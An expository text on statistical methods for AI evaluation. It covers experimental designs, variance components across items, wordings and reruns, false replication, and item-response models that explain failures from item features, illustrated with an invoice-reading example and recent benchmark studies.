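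Random draws create no fixed aliases, only chance correlations between conditions. These are typically of size $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ invoices, or about 0.01 for 6,400 invoices and 0.25 for 16 runs. Random combinations therefore suit large numbers of cheap runs, while a planned fraction is better for a few expensive ones. A condition doesn't have to appear in half the runs. *Probabilistic Factorial Experimental Design for Combinatorial Interventions* (2025) treats the probability of each condition as part of the design, which resembles a full or a fractional factorial depending on the probabilities chosen. An engineer could put a second amount on 30% of invoices to match ordinary use, though the estimates would be somewhat less precise.

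Blocking by item is more precise than giving each invoice a single combination, but it requires every version of every invoice. A compromise is to test each invoice under three or four randomly chosen combinations and compare the results within each invoice.

In *DOVE*, Habba, Arviv and colleagues (2025) crossed conditions on a much larger scale. They took 100 multiple-choice questions from each of 78 datasets and varied five features of the prompt: the symbols that number the answers (6 levels), the separator between them (7), their order (6), the wording of the instructions (13), and whether the prompt included five worked examples or none (2). This gives 6,552 versions of each question. Collecting more than 250 million answers from small open models took about 5,000 GPU hours.

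The model OLMoE scored anywhere from 1% to 99% on the HellaSwag dataset, depending on the prompt. A score of 1% is far below what guessing would achieve. Some answer orders put the correct option first, so a model that kept picking the same position could produce both extremes. If OLMoE did this, answer order accounts for most of the range and the other features matter little.

Habba and colleagues mainly report the average accuracy for each level of one feature across all levels of the others. For Mistral, different wordings changed this average by 8 points. These are main effects, and the paper has no table of interactions, although one could be computed from its data. Accuracy did vary less across prompts that included worked examples. This implies an interaction, at least on the scale of accuracy, because the effects of the other features depend on whether the examples are included.

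The other finding is that, with limited data, picking the best level of each feature separately worked better than picking the best whole prompt seen so far, until the sample reached tens of millions of answers. This may not mean that interactions are weak. The top score among thousands of prompts, with little data on each, depends heavily on luck, so picking levels separately might work better even if interactions were large.

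### Designed experiments on vision models

In *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures*, Sarkar (2026) proposes using fractional designs to choose computer-generated test images. His example tests five two-level conditions in eight cells, and he describes the main effects as unconfounded, which is too optimistic. The textbook *Tables of 2k-p Fractional Factorial Designs* lists this design as only resolution III, which means that main effects are not confounded with one another but are confounded with two-way interactions.

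The reported experiments use larger, balanced sets of images and analyse one condition at a time. In one, Sarkar trained a model on 30,000 images to recognise three shapes, with two faults planted in the images. Each shape appeared only at its own horizontal positions, so the model could learn to identify shapes by position, and the images showed only a few of the 40 possible orientations. He then measured the model's errors on 5,000 balanced images and calculated an F statistic for each condition. This statistic is the variation between the condition's levels divided by the variation within them, and a value near 1 means the condition has no visible effect.

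Orientation stood out, with an F of 45.9. Horizontal position had an F of only 2.1, lower than the 5.8 for size, where Sarkar had planted no fault. This is probably because the position fault is an interaction with shape. A model that relies on position will get one shape right and the other two wrong at each position, so its average error is about the same at every position. A table of errors by shape and position would make the failures obvious. Sarkar's test did find position significant because the sample was large, and he notes that conditions with strong interactions may need a joint analysis.

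Further training on 3,000 images chosen to correct the two faults raised accuracy from 49.9% to 79.0%, but the same number of images drawn at random from all combinations raised it to 82.4%. The diagnosis helped explain the failures but did not produce better training data than random selection.

An F statistic also can't replace a multiplier. In another experiment, where a model divided images into labelled regions, retraining raised its score from 0.948 to 0.998 out of 1, while the F for camera angle rose from 2.2 to 134.5. Sarkar concludes that the model had become sensitive to camera angle instead of the background. But errors had almost disappeared, and if the variation within levels shrank with them, even a tiny effect of camera angle could give a very large F. The error rates in each cell would show which explanation is right.

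## Separating variation between items, wordings and reruns

Suppose the engineer tests 2,000 invoices with and without a second amount, under five wordings of the instructions, and runs every combination ten times. That gives 200,000 results but far fewer independent observations, because all 100 results for one invoice depend on how hard that invoice is. To work out how precise the study is, the engineer has to know how much of the variation comes from invoices, wordings and reruns respectively.

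### A model for one result

Let $p$ be the probability that the component misreads invoice $i$ under wording $v$, and let $x$ be 1 if the invoice shows a second amount and 0 if it doesn't. Then

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \mu + \beta x + a_i + w_v + d_i x$$

Here $\mu$ is the log odds of failure for an average invoice under an average wording when the second amount is absent, and $\beta$ is the average effect of adding the second amount. The item effect $a_i$ is large for a hard invoice, and the wording effect $w_v$ is large for instructions that cause more failures on every invoice. The item-by-condition effect $d_i$ is the difference between the second amount's effect on invoice $i$ and the average effect $\beta$.

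These terms set the probability of failure, and rerun noise determines whether a given run fails. The engineer can write this noise as one more term by adding a random number $e$, drawn afresh for each run from the bell-shaped logistic distribution, and counting a failure whenever the total is above zero.

Statisticians call the variance of each effect a variance component and the whole equation a generalized linear mixed model. Keller and colleagues recommend such models for AI benchmarks, partly because the models also estimate each item's difficulty. NIST illustrates the approach with results from 22 language models on three benchmarks.

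To estimate the components separately, the engineer needs a crossed design, in which every invoice appears under every wording and at both levels of the condition.

| Component | What it means for the invoice reader | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Some invoices are hard under any wording | Invoices differ in their average over all wordings and reruns |
| Wording | One version of the instructions causes more failures | Wordings differ in their average over the same invoices |
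| Item-by-condition | The second amount misleads the model on some invoices only | The gap between the two versions differs between invoices by more than rerun noise explains |
| Rerun | The same input gets different answers | Reruns of an identical input disagree |

If each invoice had its own wording, the engineer couldn't tell a hard invoice from a bad wording. Reruns are also needed, to separate interactions from noise. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, crossed lesson transcripts, rating tasks, language models and prompts, and they note that the interaction of all four can't be separated from the remaining noise. For the same reason, the shares of variance that Romanou and colleagues attributed to edits were only upper bounds.

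This way of splitting up variation comes from generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book on measuring people's behaviour. An examiner who wants reliable essay marks can add essays, raters or occasions, and can use the theory to work out which addition helps most. A first study estimates how much variation comes from each source, and a second calculation, called the decision study, uses those estimates to predict the precision of any other design.

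The calculations below use failure probabilities instead of log odds because the arithmetic is easier to follow. The variance components have different sizes on the two scales.

### Why reruns can't replace items

Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of a single result and $\rho$ the within-item correlation, meaning the correlation between two reruns of the same item. The sum of $R$ reruns contains $R$ variances and $R(R-1)$ covariances, each equal to $\rho\sigma^2$, so the variance of their average is

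$$\frac{R\sigma^2 + R(R-1)\rho\sigma^2}{R^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{R}\,\bigl[1+(R-1)\rho\bigr]$$

Independent results would give $\sigma^2/R$. The factor in brackets, $1+(R-1)\rho$, is the design effect. With a correlation of 0.8 and ten reruns it is 8.2, so 20,000 runs on 2,000 invoices estimate the average failure rate only as precisely as 20,000/8.2, or about 2,440, runs on separate invoices. Even unlimited reruns of the same invoices would only match 2,000/0.8 = 2,500 runs on separate invoices.

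The correlation can be much lower. When the engineer reran the 2,000 clean invoices from the section on matched pairs, 16 failed both times and 48 failed once. The correlation is therefore (0.008 − 0.02²)/(0.02 × 0.98) = 0.39, and running each invoice ten times would estimate the error rate about as precisely as running 4,450 separate invoices once.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured this correlation for language models that write code. They gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems under two prompts, with five runs each, and an automatic judge tested all 15,840 programs. Among the 14 models with comparable settings, the correlation ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, with a median of 0.744. On average, a model passed or failed all five runs on about 80% of the problems, so there was little variation between runs to average out. Compared with a single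 run, unlimited reruns would have narrowed the confidence interval by 14% for the median model and by 23% at most.

Treating the five runs of each problem as independent would give an interval about half as wide as it should be for a claim about new problems, and about twice as wide as it should be for a claim about these 99 problems only. With correct intervals for new problems, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs in the ranking were too close to separate. Zhou and colleagues used a low temperature of 0.3 and a benchmark with few problems of middling difficulty, which both raise the correlation between runs of the same problem, so their figures may not apply to other tests.

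Reruns can still be worth buying when items are expensive. If a new item costs $c_{item}$ to prepare and a run costs $c_{run}$, the most precise design for a given budget has

$$R^* = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}\cdot\frac{c_{item}}{c_{run}}}$$

runs per item. If the correlation is 0.8 and a clerk's check of an invoice costs 100 times as much as a run, the best number is five. Zhou and colleagues add that two or three reruns are enough for a rough estimate of the correlation itself.

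In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) tested ten reasoning strategies on one model and 12 models with one prompting set-up, on six tasks, with 30 runs of every configuration. They measured repeat effects, which are shifts in a whole run, such as a seventh run that goes better on most items. These explained only 1.2% of the variance for strategies and 0.6% for models. Those figures understate how much results vary between runs, because when a system gets an item right in one run and wrong in the next, most of that variation ends up in the unexplained part, which was 24.8% for strategies and 26.7% for models. Differences between tasks, items and systems, and interactions between them, accounted for most of the rest. Averaging over many items reduces the unexplained variation, but what remains can still affect a ranking. On one task, the best strategy beat its nearest competitor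 in only 77% of paired runs.

Setting the temperature to zero may not remove rerun noise. Potatmitis and colleagues found about as much variation between runs at zero as at 0.7. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a further reason not to do it. Suppose a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chances of being right are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance between questions is then 1/12 and the average rerun variance is 1/6, for a total of 1/4. At temperature zero the model always gives its more likely answer, so every chance above one half becomes 1 and every other chance becomes 0. This removes the rerun noise but raises the variance between questions to 1/4, so the total is unchanged. A single run per question is no more precise than before, and averaging over reruns no longer reduces the variance.

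Items can also resemble one another. Miller applied clustered standard errors to tests whose questions come in groups. On DROP, which asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was three times the usual one. On a set of 250 maths questions, each in ten languages, it was 1.9 times the usual one. Invoices from one supplier share a layout, so the engineer should treat each supplier as a group. Rewordings of one item also form a group, so *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) estimates uncertainty by resampling whole questions with all their paraphrases.

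### What pairing leaves behind

The two versions of an invoice in a matched pair share the same item effect $a_i$, so subtracting one result from the other removes it. The item-by-condition effect $d_i$ is present in only one version and therefore remains. Miller's formula for comparing two models on the same questions also works for two levels of a condition. With $N$ invoices and $R$ runs of each version,

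$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{average difference}) = \frac{1}{N}\left(\omega^2 + \frac{\sigma_0^2+\sigma_1^2}{R}\right)$$

where $\omega^2$ is the variance, across invoices, of the true change in failure probability, and $\sigma_0^2$ and $\sigma_1^2$ are the average rerun variances without and with the second amount.

In the earlier example, 60 of 2,000 invoices failed only with the second amount and 20 only without it, so the difference for a single invoice has a variance of 0.0396. Two runs of an invoice that fails with probability $p$ disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is twice the rerun variance. The results of 48 clean invoices changed in a rerun, so $\sigma_0^2$ is 48/4,000 = 0.012. If the engineer also reruns the invoices with the second amount and 64 results change, $\sigma_1^2$ is 64/4,000 = 0.016, and $\omega^2$ is 0.0396 − 0.012 − 0.016 = 0.0116.

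The average difference is two percentage points. Its 95% margin of error is 0.87 points with one run of each version, 0.53 with ten and 0.47 with unlimited runs. Going from one run to ten narrows this margin by 40%, but narrows the margin for the failure rate with a second amount by only 21%, because that rate still includes the item effect. Reducing the margin for the difference below 0.47 points requires more invoices.

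The square root of $\omega^2$ is 0.108. The effect of the second amount therefore has a standard deviation of about 11 points between invoices, around an average of two. A multiplier of 2 tells the reader nothing about this spread. Here are two populations of 2,000 invoices with the same average multiplier:

| Population | Invoices | Failure probability without | With | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
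| A | 67 | 10% | 70% | 7 |
| | 73 | 46% | 46% | 1 |
| | 1,860 | 0% | 0% | None |
| B | 160 | 25% | 50% | 2 |
| | 1,840 | 0% | 0% | None |

In population A, the second amount makes the model much more likely to misread 67 invoices and has no effect on the others. If those 67 share a layout, the company could remove the whole effect by sending invoices with that layout to a clerk. In population B, the second amount makes the model moderately more likely to misread every invoice that it sometimes misreads. If the engineer runs each version once, both populations produce the same expected counts: 20 invoices fail in both versions, 60 only with the second amount and 20 only without it.

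Reruns can distinguish the two populations. Between two runs of the clean versions, the outcome changes for about 48 invoices in A and 60 in B. Chance could hide a difference that small, but ten reruns of each version would make the difference between the populations clear, because A has invoices that fail about once in ten runs without the second amount and seven times with it.

The spread also depends on the scale. In population B, the odds ratio is 3 for all 160 invoices that ever fail, so there is no item-by-condition effect on the log-odds scale. On the probability scale, $\omega^2$ is still 0.0046, because the second amount raises the probability of failure by 25 percentage points for some invoices and leaves it at zero for those that never fail.

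### Reporting the spread

Along with the average multiplier, the engineer should report the standard deviation of the change between items, after subtracting rerun noise as above. Alternatively, a fitted log-odds model gives a range. If the average log odds ratio is 1.1 and $d_i$ has a standard deviation of 0.5, the middle 95% of invoices have odds ratios from about 1.1 to 8.0. This range assumes that the effects follow a bell curve. That assumption would fit population A badly because its invoices fall into separate groups.

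Counting items by size of effect avoids that assumption. The engineer might report that the second amount doubles the failure rate on average, raises the failure probability from about 10% to 70% on 67 of 2,000 invoices, and has no visible effect on the rest. But the largest observed changes are partly due to chance in the reruns, so the true changes on those invoices are smaller. To correct for this, the engineer can use five of the ten reruns to identify the sensitive invoices and the other five to measure the effect on them.

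### When wording counts as error

A wording that makes every invoice harder shifts the whole average, and testing more invoices doesn't reduce that shift. In a simplified form of the formula that Messing uses for planning, a crossed study with $N$ items, $V$ wordings and $R$ reruns has

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{average}) = \frac{\sigma^2_{item}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{wording}}{V} + \frac{\sigma^2_{item\times wording}}{NV} + \frac{\sigma^2_{rerun}}{NVR}$$

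If wordings shift the failure rate with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, a study with one wording has a standard error of at least 0.5 points, however many invoices it includes. Using five wordings reduces their contribution to the standard error to 0.22 points. The shift cancels when the engineer compares two levels of a condition under the same wordings, but any wording-by-condition effect remains. Such an effect would arise if one version of the instructions included a warning about old balances.

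Whether differences between wordings count as error depends on the claim. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, propose a rule that matches the distinction between random and fixed factors in generalizability theory. If the reported result doesn't name the setting, and its versions are interchangeable, the analyst averages over them and treats their differences as noise. If the result names the setting, as in "accuracy with two worked examples", the analyst reports each setting separately. A company that always uses one prompt can treat that prompt as fixed and drop the wording term.

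Li and Ni show that when analysts average over a setting they should have named, they can hide a change in which model does better. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the small model Qwen2-1.5B trailed Llama-3.2-3B by 3.8 points without worked examples and led by 16.6 points with two. On average, Qwen led by 6.4 points.

They also measured how well one prompt identifies the hard items. Fifteen open models answered 2,365 questions under four wordings and four orders of the answer options, both with and without worked examples. The reliability of item difficulty, meaning the share of the differences between items that would reappear under another configuration, was at most 0.65 for every model when measured with one configuration. If $\rho_1$ is that reliability, the average of $K$ configurations has a reliability of

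$$\rho_K = \frac{K\rho_1}{1+(K-1)\rho_1}$$

so four configurations would raise 0.65 to 0.88. The models were small, with at most seven billion parameters, and the estimate pools prompts with and without examples, so reliability within one setting may be higher. Still, an engineer who lists the sensitive invoices after testing one wording should expect a second wording to produce a somewhat different list.

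In Messing's own measurements, the largest source of error differed between tests. He analysed 141 responses from a safety benchmark, AILuminate, which three language models graded. Differences involving the graders made up 73% of the variance of the average score, and the wording of the grading prompt alone made up less than 0.5%. On MMLU, which has a fixed answer key, differences between questions made up about 80%, and the terms involving wording made up 2.7%. Messing excluded a fifth wording because it left out the instruction to answer with a letter, which caused many responses to be cut off. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised the share for wording to 70%. The wording component therefore depends heavily on which wordings the analyst accepts as versions of the same task.

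Reruns contributed less than 0.5% of the variance in the safety test, but this isn't comparable with the quarter that ReasonBENCH left unexplained. Messing calculates shares of the variance in the final average, after dividing each component by the number of items, wordings, graders or reruns. Rerun noise has the largest divisor, so its share shrinks the most.

Some published intervals reflect only the variation between reruns. Messing reanalysed Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests AI agents on 89 command-line tasks. The published intervals, based on reruns of the same tasks, did not overlap for four of the 16 neighbouring pairs of models. After he added the variation between tasks and between harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools), the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

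### Reruns counted as participants

In the most extreme form of this mistake, called false replication, an analyst counts repeated measurements of one unit as separate units. Suppose the engineer tests 20 invoices with a second amount and 20 others without one, and runs each 190 times. With a within-item correlation of 0.8, the design effect is 1 + 189 × 0.8, or about 152. If the second amount had no effect and the engineer treated all 7,600 runs as independent, the F statistic would be roughly 150 on average instead of about 1. The engineer would then report a chance difference between two small groups of invoices as overwhelming evidence of an effect.

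Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Expressing Social Emotions*, ran into this problem when they compared six language models with 598 people in the United States, Mexico and Chile who had rated how strongly they would express 12 emotions in four situations. The researchers gave the models the same questions and a nationality to imitate, ran each prompt 190 times and treated every run as a participant. For the GPT model, the largest F statistic was 167,746. Another effect had an F of 6,415 but explained only 1.3% of the variance.

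Bhattacharyya and colleagues acknowledge that these values are inflated, because a model that gives nearly the same rating every time produces repeated measures, not new participants. They switched to the Mann–Whitney test, which compares ranks instead of averages but also assumes independent observations, so its p-values have the same problem. The models' average ratings may still differ from people's in the way the paper describes.

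A sounder analysis would first average the 190 runs of each prompt. For the eight social emotions in the main comparison, this leaves 32 numbers per model and nationality, one for each emotion in each situation. The paper's main claim is that the models express emotions that connect people, such as friendliness, more strongly than emotions that set a person apart, such as pride. This claim rests on four emotions of each kind, and more reruns would not increase that number.

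## Explaining which items fail from their features

The model in the previous section gave every invoice its own difficulty but did not explain why some invoices are harder than others. An engineer who can trace difficulty to an invoice's features can predict failures on new invoices and decide which conditions to test experimentally. Exam designers have long had the same problem, and they address it with item response models, in which success depends on the test-taker's ability and the item's difficulty.

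### From one difficulty to a sum of features

Georg Rasch's model of 1960 is the simplest of these. If AI model $m$ has ability $\theta_m$ and item $i$ has difficulty $b_i$, the probability of success $p$ follows

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \theta_m - b_i$$

The log odds of failure are $b_i - \theta_m$, the item's difficulty minus the model's ability. When the two are equal, the model succeeds half the time. Because only the difference matters, the engineer can set the zero point anywhere, such as at the difficulty of a plain printed invoice with one amount.

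Gerhard Fischer's linear logistic test model (1973) replaces the separate difficulties with a weighted sum of features:

$$b_i = \sum_k w_k q_{ik}$$

Here $q_{ik}$ is 1 if item $i$ has feature $k$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_k$ is the weight of that feature. Von Davier (2026), in *The Computational Assessment Stack*, traces a line from this model to the general framework that De Boeck and Wilson published in 2004, called explanatory item response theory. That framework also allows a residual $\varepsilon_i$ for whatever the features miss:

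$$b_i = \sum_k w_k q_{ik} + \varepsilon_i$$

Adding $w$ to the difficulty adds $w$ to the log odds of failure, which multiplies the odds of failure by $e^w$. Suppose the engineer codes two features of existing invoices and estimates a weight of 1.9 for a second amount and 1.6 for handwriting. The odds multipliers are then 6.7 and 5.0. For a model with an ability of 4.6, the illustrative failure rates are:

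| Invoice | Difficulty | Log odds of failure | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | −4.6 | 1.0% |
| Second amount | 1.9 | −2.7 | 6.3% |
| Handwritten | 1.6 | −3.0 | 4.7% |
| Both | 3.5 | −1.1 | 25.0% |

A weaker model with an ability of 3.6 fails on 2.7% of plain invoices and 47.5% of those with both features. Having both features multiplies the odds of failure by 33 for either model, but it multiplies the probability of failure by 25 for the stronger model and 18 for the weaker one.

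Fischer's version treats all handwritten invoices with a second amount as equally hard, which is rarely true. If the residual has a standard deviation of 1, the middle 95% of these invoices have failure probabilities from about 4% to 70%. Leaving out the residual also makes the weights look too precise, because they are still estimated from 200 invoices, however many runs or models the engineer adds.

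### Coding the features

Explaining failures from features requires deciding which features each item has. Experts can label the items by hand, a language model can label them using written instructions, or a program can search for features that separate hard items from easy ones.

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa and colleagues at METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, had two contractors and a researcher label tasks for "messiness factors". These are features that the team expected to make a task harder for agents.

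Coding thousands of items by hand takes a lot of work. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o instead. For their project, ADeLe, they wrote 18 rubrics, each for rating how much a question demands of one thing, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science. Each rubric runs from 0 to "5+" and describes every level with examples. GPT-4o then rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on all 18 scales.

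Cui, Debelak and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Something Hard(er)?*, used a language model to find the features. They estimated the difficulty of each question with a Rasch model, using the recorded answers of up to 5,000 language models. They then showed Gemini 3.1 Pro sets of hard and easy questions and asked what distinguished them. A second model marked whether each question had each proposed feature, and a regression kept the most useful features. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, this reduced 376 proposals to 40 features. The table gives four of the leading features, with odds multipliers calculated from the published differences in difficulty.

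| Feature | Share of 200 test questions | Extra difficulty | Odds multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results of one step feed the next | 51% | 1.50 | 4.5 |
| Solver must derive a rate, ratio or percentage | 9% | 2.04 | 7.7 |
| Solver must set up and solve an equation | 4% | 1.43 | 4.2 |
| The answer key contains an error | 1% | 3.70 | 40 |

These differences compare questions with and without each feature, without adjusting for the other features. The largest is based on only two questions and measures a fault in the benchmark, because a model gets no credit for solving such a problem correctly. Finding that fault is still useful. An engineer who runs a similar search on invoices should expect to find mistakes in the answer key early.

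**Checking agreement.** If two coders often disagree about whether an invoice has a crowded layout, a weight for crowded layouts means little. The simplest check is the share of invoices on which they agree, but this can mislead when a feature is rare. Suppose two clerks each flag 50 of 1,000 invoices as crowded and have only 20 of those in common. They agree on 94% of invoices, mostly because both leave the ordinary ones unflagged. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that chance would produce:

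$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e} = \frac{0.94-0.905}{1-0.905} = 0.37$$

A value of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, so these clerks need a clearer definition.

For ADeLe, five people rated a sample of questions. Their agreement averaged 0.83 on the index $r_{WG}$, which compares the spread of the ratings with the spread of random ones. Under the usual definition of the index, 0.83 on a six-level scale corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.7 of a level. The five then settled on consensus ratings, and GPT-4o's agreement with these averaged 0.86. Unlike kappa, $r_{WG}$ doesn't correct for scales on which nearly every item has the same rating. Most of the benchmarks have a level of 0 for reasoning about other people's minds, so raters can agree closely on that scale without being able to tell its higher levels apart.

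Coding errors unrelated to failures pull a weight toward zero. If a feature makes failure five times as likely but only half of the flagged invoices really have it, the flagged group fails only about three times as often as ordinary invoices. Errors related to failures are harder to deal with. A language model that codes invoices for a second amount may miss it on the same faint scans that the invoice reader misreads, and the weight would then leave out some of the worst cases. Von Davier recommends recording whether each link between an item and a skill is only an expert's claim or has support from response data, and the same record would be useful for invoice features.

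### Testing the weights on unseen items

With enough features, a regression can appear to explain any set of difficulties. If the engineer coded 200 invoices for 50 features unrelated to difficulty, the regression would still explain about 25% of the variance on average (50/199). The engineer therefore has to estimate the weights on one set of invoices and test the predictions on another.

Cui and colleagues used item features to predict difficulty on three benchmarks. They measured the predictions by $R^2$, the share of the variance in difficulty that the predictions account for. On unseen items, $R^2$ can be negative, which means that predicting the average difficulty for every item would have been more accurate.

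| Benchmark | Features found by the search | RoBERTa, a small language model trained to predict difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| BBH-structured (logic puzzles) | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Winogrande (working out what a sentence refers to) | 0.09 | −0.04 |

People can read the features, which predict about as well as a trained model on the first two benchmarks. But the typical error on GSM8K is 1.44 on the log-odds scale, a factor of about four in the odds of failure. These predictions would help an engineer choose which invoices to send to a clerk, but they are too rough to estimate a single invoice's failure rate.

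The new items should also differ from the old ones the way real new inputs will. Because invoices from one supplier share a layout, the engineer should hold out all the invoices from some suppliers.

In the 2025 ADeLe preprint, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues trained a predictor for each of 15 language models. Each predictor used ratings of a question on 18 demands, plus a rating of how hard its answer is to guess, to predict whether the model would answer correctly. They scored the predictors by AUROC, the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is guessing.

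| Questions held out | ADeLe ratings | Language model fine-tuned on the question text |
|---|---|---|
| Random questions | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Whole tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Whole benchmarks | 0.75 | Lower, after what the preprint calls a drastic drop |

On familiar material, the ratings were no better than the raw text. They did better than the raw text on new tasks and benchmarks, probably because the fine-tuned model had learned details of the old ones. The ratings also became less accurate on this new material, especially for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1. All 15 models are now old, and according to the preprint, too few questions were hard enough to challenge the best of them.

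ADeLe's predictor is a random forest, which averages many decision trees. It can capture interactions between features that a weighted sum would miss, but it doesn't produce a weight or odds multiplier for each feature. An engineer who wants multipliers has to fit an explanatory item response model to the same ratings and check whether it predicts nearly as well.

### Features that are harder for one model

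A shared weight assumes that a feature adds the same difficulty for every model. To check this, the engineer compares models of equal overall ability. Suppose models A and B each read 5,000 different invoices drawn from the same population, and each misreads 100 (illustrative figures):

| | Handwritten, 1,000 invoices | Printed, 4,000 invoices | Odds ratio for handwriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 wrong (6%) | 40 wrong (1%) | 6.3 |
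| Model B | 20 wrong (2%) | 80 wrong (2%) | 1.0 |
| Both together | 80 wrong (4%) | 120 wrong (1.5%) | 2.7 |

Handwriting multiplies the odds of failure by 6.3 for A and has no effect on B. The shared multiplier of 2.7 is wrong for both, and it would rise if the pool included more models like A. Exam designers call this differential item functioning. They look for questions that are harder for one group of people than for another of the same ability, for example because the wording assumes knowledge that only the second group has.

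In the item response model, the engineer can add a term for each combination of model and feature and test whether it differs from zero. Here, the odds ratio for A is 6.3 times that for B, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3.3 to 12, so chance is a poor explanation. The test can't show whether A is unusually bad at handwriting or unusually good at print, because with equal totals, a weakness in one also appears as a strength in the other. To decide between them, the engineer needs good reason to think that some set of invoices is equally hard for both models.

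Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, used a term of this kind. They asked 17 open-weight models to grade students' short answers to science questions, with expert grades as the answer key. Each student answer was an item, and several answers belonged to the same question. Their model for a correct grade was

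$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \theta_i - b_j + u_{i,t(j)}$$

where $u_{i,t(j)}$ is the amount by which grader $i$ does better or worse on question $t(j)$ than its ability predicts. They estimated these offsets with a stronger pull toward zero than the abilities and difficulties, so that a model would not get a large offset on the strength of a few answers. Replacing the question with a feature such as handwriting would give the test described above.

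Cong and colleagues also found that graders with similar overall scores lost accuracy at different rates as answers became harder. Under a Rasch model, graders of equal ability should lose accuracy at the same rate. Each grader's rate was fairly consistent across the two sets of answers, with a correlation of 0.84, so the differences between graders seem to be real. One solution is to give each grader its own slope, so that the same increase in difficulty can lower accuracy more for some graders than for others.

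The ADeLe results show larger differences. Scores on the knowledge scales depended mostly on a model's size, while models trained to reason step by step gained most on logical and quantitative reasoning. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore gave each model a separate ability on every scale, defined as the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. They estimated each model's abilities from its own results alone, so adding newer models to the study would not change them. Adding models could change the estimates from a Rasch analysis, because its item difficulties depend on which models were tested.

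### When a weight is not an effect

The main limit of these methods is that the features of existing items are correlated. The weight of 1.9 for a second amount came from invoices as suppliers sent them, so if the engineer did not code scan quality, the weight may include part of the effect of poor scans. It would still predict failures well as long as the two features stayed correlated, but it would overstate how many failures the company could prevent by removing old balances.

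METR's work has this problem on a larger scale. Its main regression is close to an explanatory model with one feature, the time $t$ that a skilled person needs for the task:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)$$

Here $h$ is the agent's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and $\beta$ is the slope for that agent. If $\beta$ were 0.7, each doubling of task length would double the odds of failure, and the agent would fail about 89% of tasks eight times as long as its horizon.

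Kwa and colleagues found that messier tasks tended to take people longer, and that very few short tasks were messy. Agents did badly on tasks that were both long and messy, but with so few short, messy tasks, a regression that includes both features provides little evidence of how much each contributes to the difficulty. Kwa and colleagues chose the messiness factors partly because these seemed to make tasks harder for the models of the time. They therefore expect the factors to look more harmful than they should, and to explain failures less well for much older or newer models.

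Longer tasks tend to make other demands in ADeLe too, where the "volume" scale, based on the logarithm of the time a competent person needs, correlates strongly with many of the cognitive demands. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues say that comparing a model's abilities with a question's demands explains failure causally, and they predict what would happen if one ability were lower. The scales are useful because they predict results on new benchmarks accurately, but this doesn't establish that lowering one demand alone would have the predicted effect.

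Cong and colleagues found that student answers were harder to grade when another language model judged that they followed less clearly from the reference answer. The correlations with difficulty were −0.30 and −0.26 in the two sets of answers, so this feature accounts for less than a tenth of the variance. Noise in the difficulty estimates weakens the correlation only slightly. Estimates from two halves of the graders correlated at 0.79, and correcting for that would strengthen the −0.30 only to about −0.32. They caution that the associations do not establish what causes the difficulty.

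A minimal-pair test on the same feature can settle the question. In the earlier pair test, 60 invoices failed only with the second amount and 20 only without it, which gave an odds ratio of 3 for a given invoice. The logarithm of 3 is 1.10 (95% confidence interval 0.59 to 1.60), which is on the same scale as a feature weight. If the weight of 1.9 is precise, the second amount multiplies the odds of failure by about 3, and whatever accompanies it on real invoices multiplies them by a further 2.2. The engineer can keep 1.9 for predicting which invoices will fail, but should use 1.10 to decide whether to blank out old balances. Since the company would be removing balances, the most relevant pairs are made by deleting the balance from invoices that already have one.

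Cui and colleagues ran this type of test on the features they had discovered. They used one language model to rewrite questions by adding or removing one feature, and two others to check each new version and its answer. They then compared the accuracy of 16 or 17 small open models on the original and edited questions.

| Benchmark and edit | Edited questions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
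| GSM8K, made harder | 141 | 45.0% | 29.8% |
| GSM8K, made easier | 51 | 25.6% | 57.8% |
| BBH-structured, made harder | 67 | 60.6% | 36.8% |
| BBH-structured, made easier | 55 | 36.8% | 65.3% |

Accuracy moved in the expected direction each time, which is much better evidence of cause than a correlation. The sizes of the changes are less certain, because only the edited questions were newly run, while the scores on the original questions came from earlier evaluations. A change in the test set-up could therefore have raised or lowered all the "after" scores. If the GSM8K edits shifted accuracy by about 24 points in each direction, a general rise of about 8 points would produce the results in the table. The checks could have contributed to such a rise, since they would remove faulty answer keys from the edited questions but not from the originals. Running both versions under the same conditions,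 along with a neutral rewrite, would remove most of this doubt.

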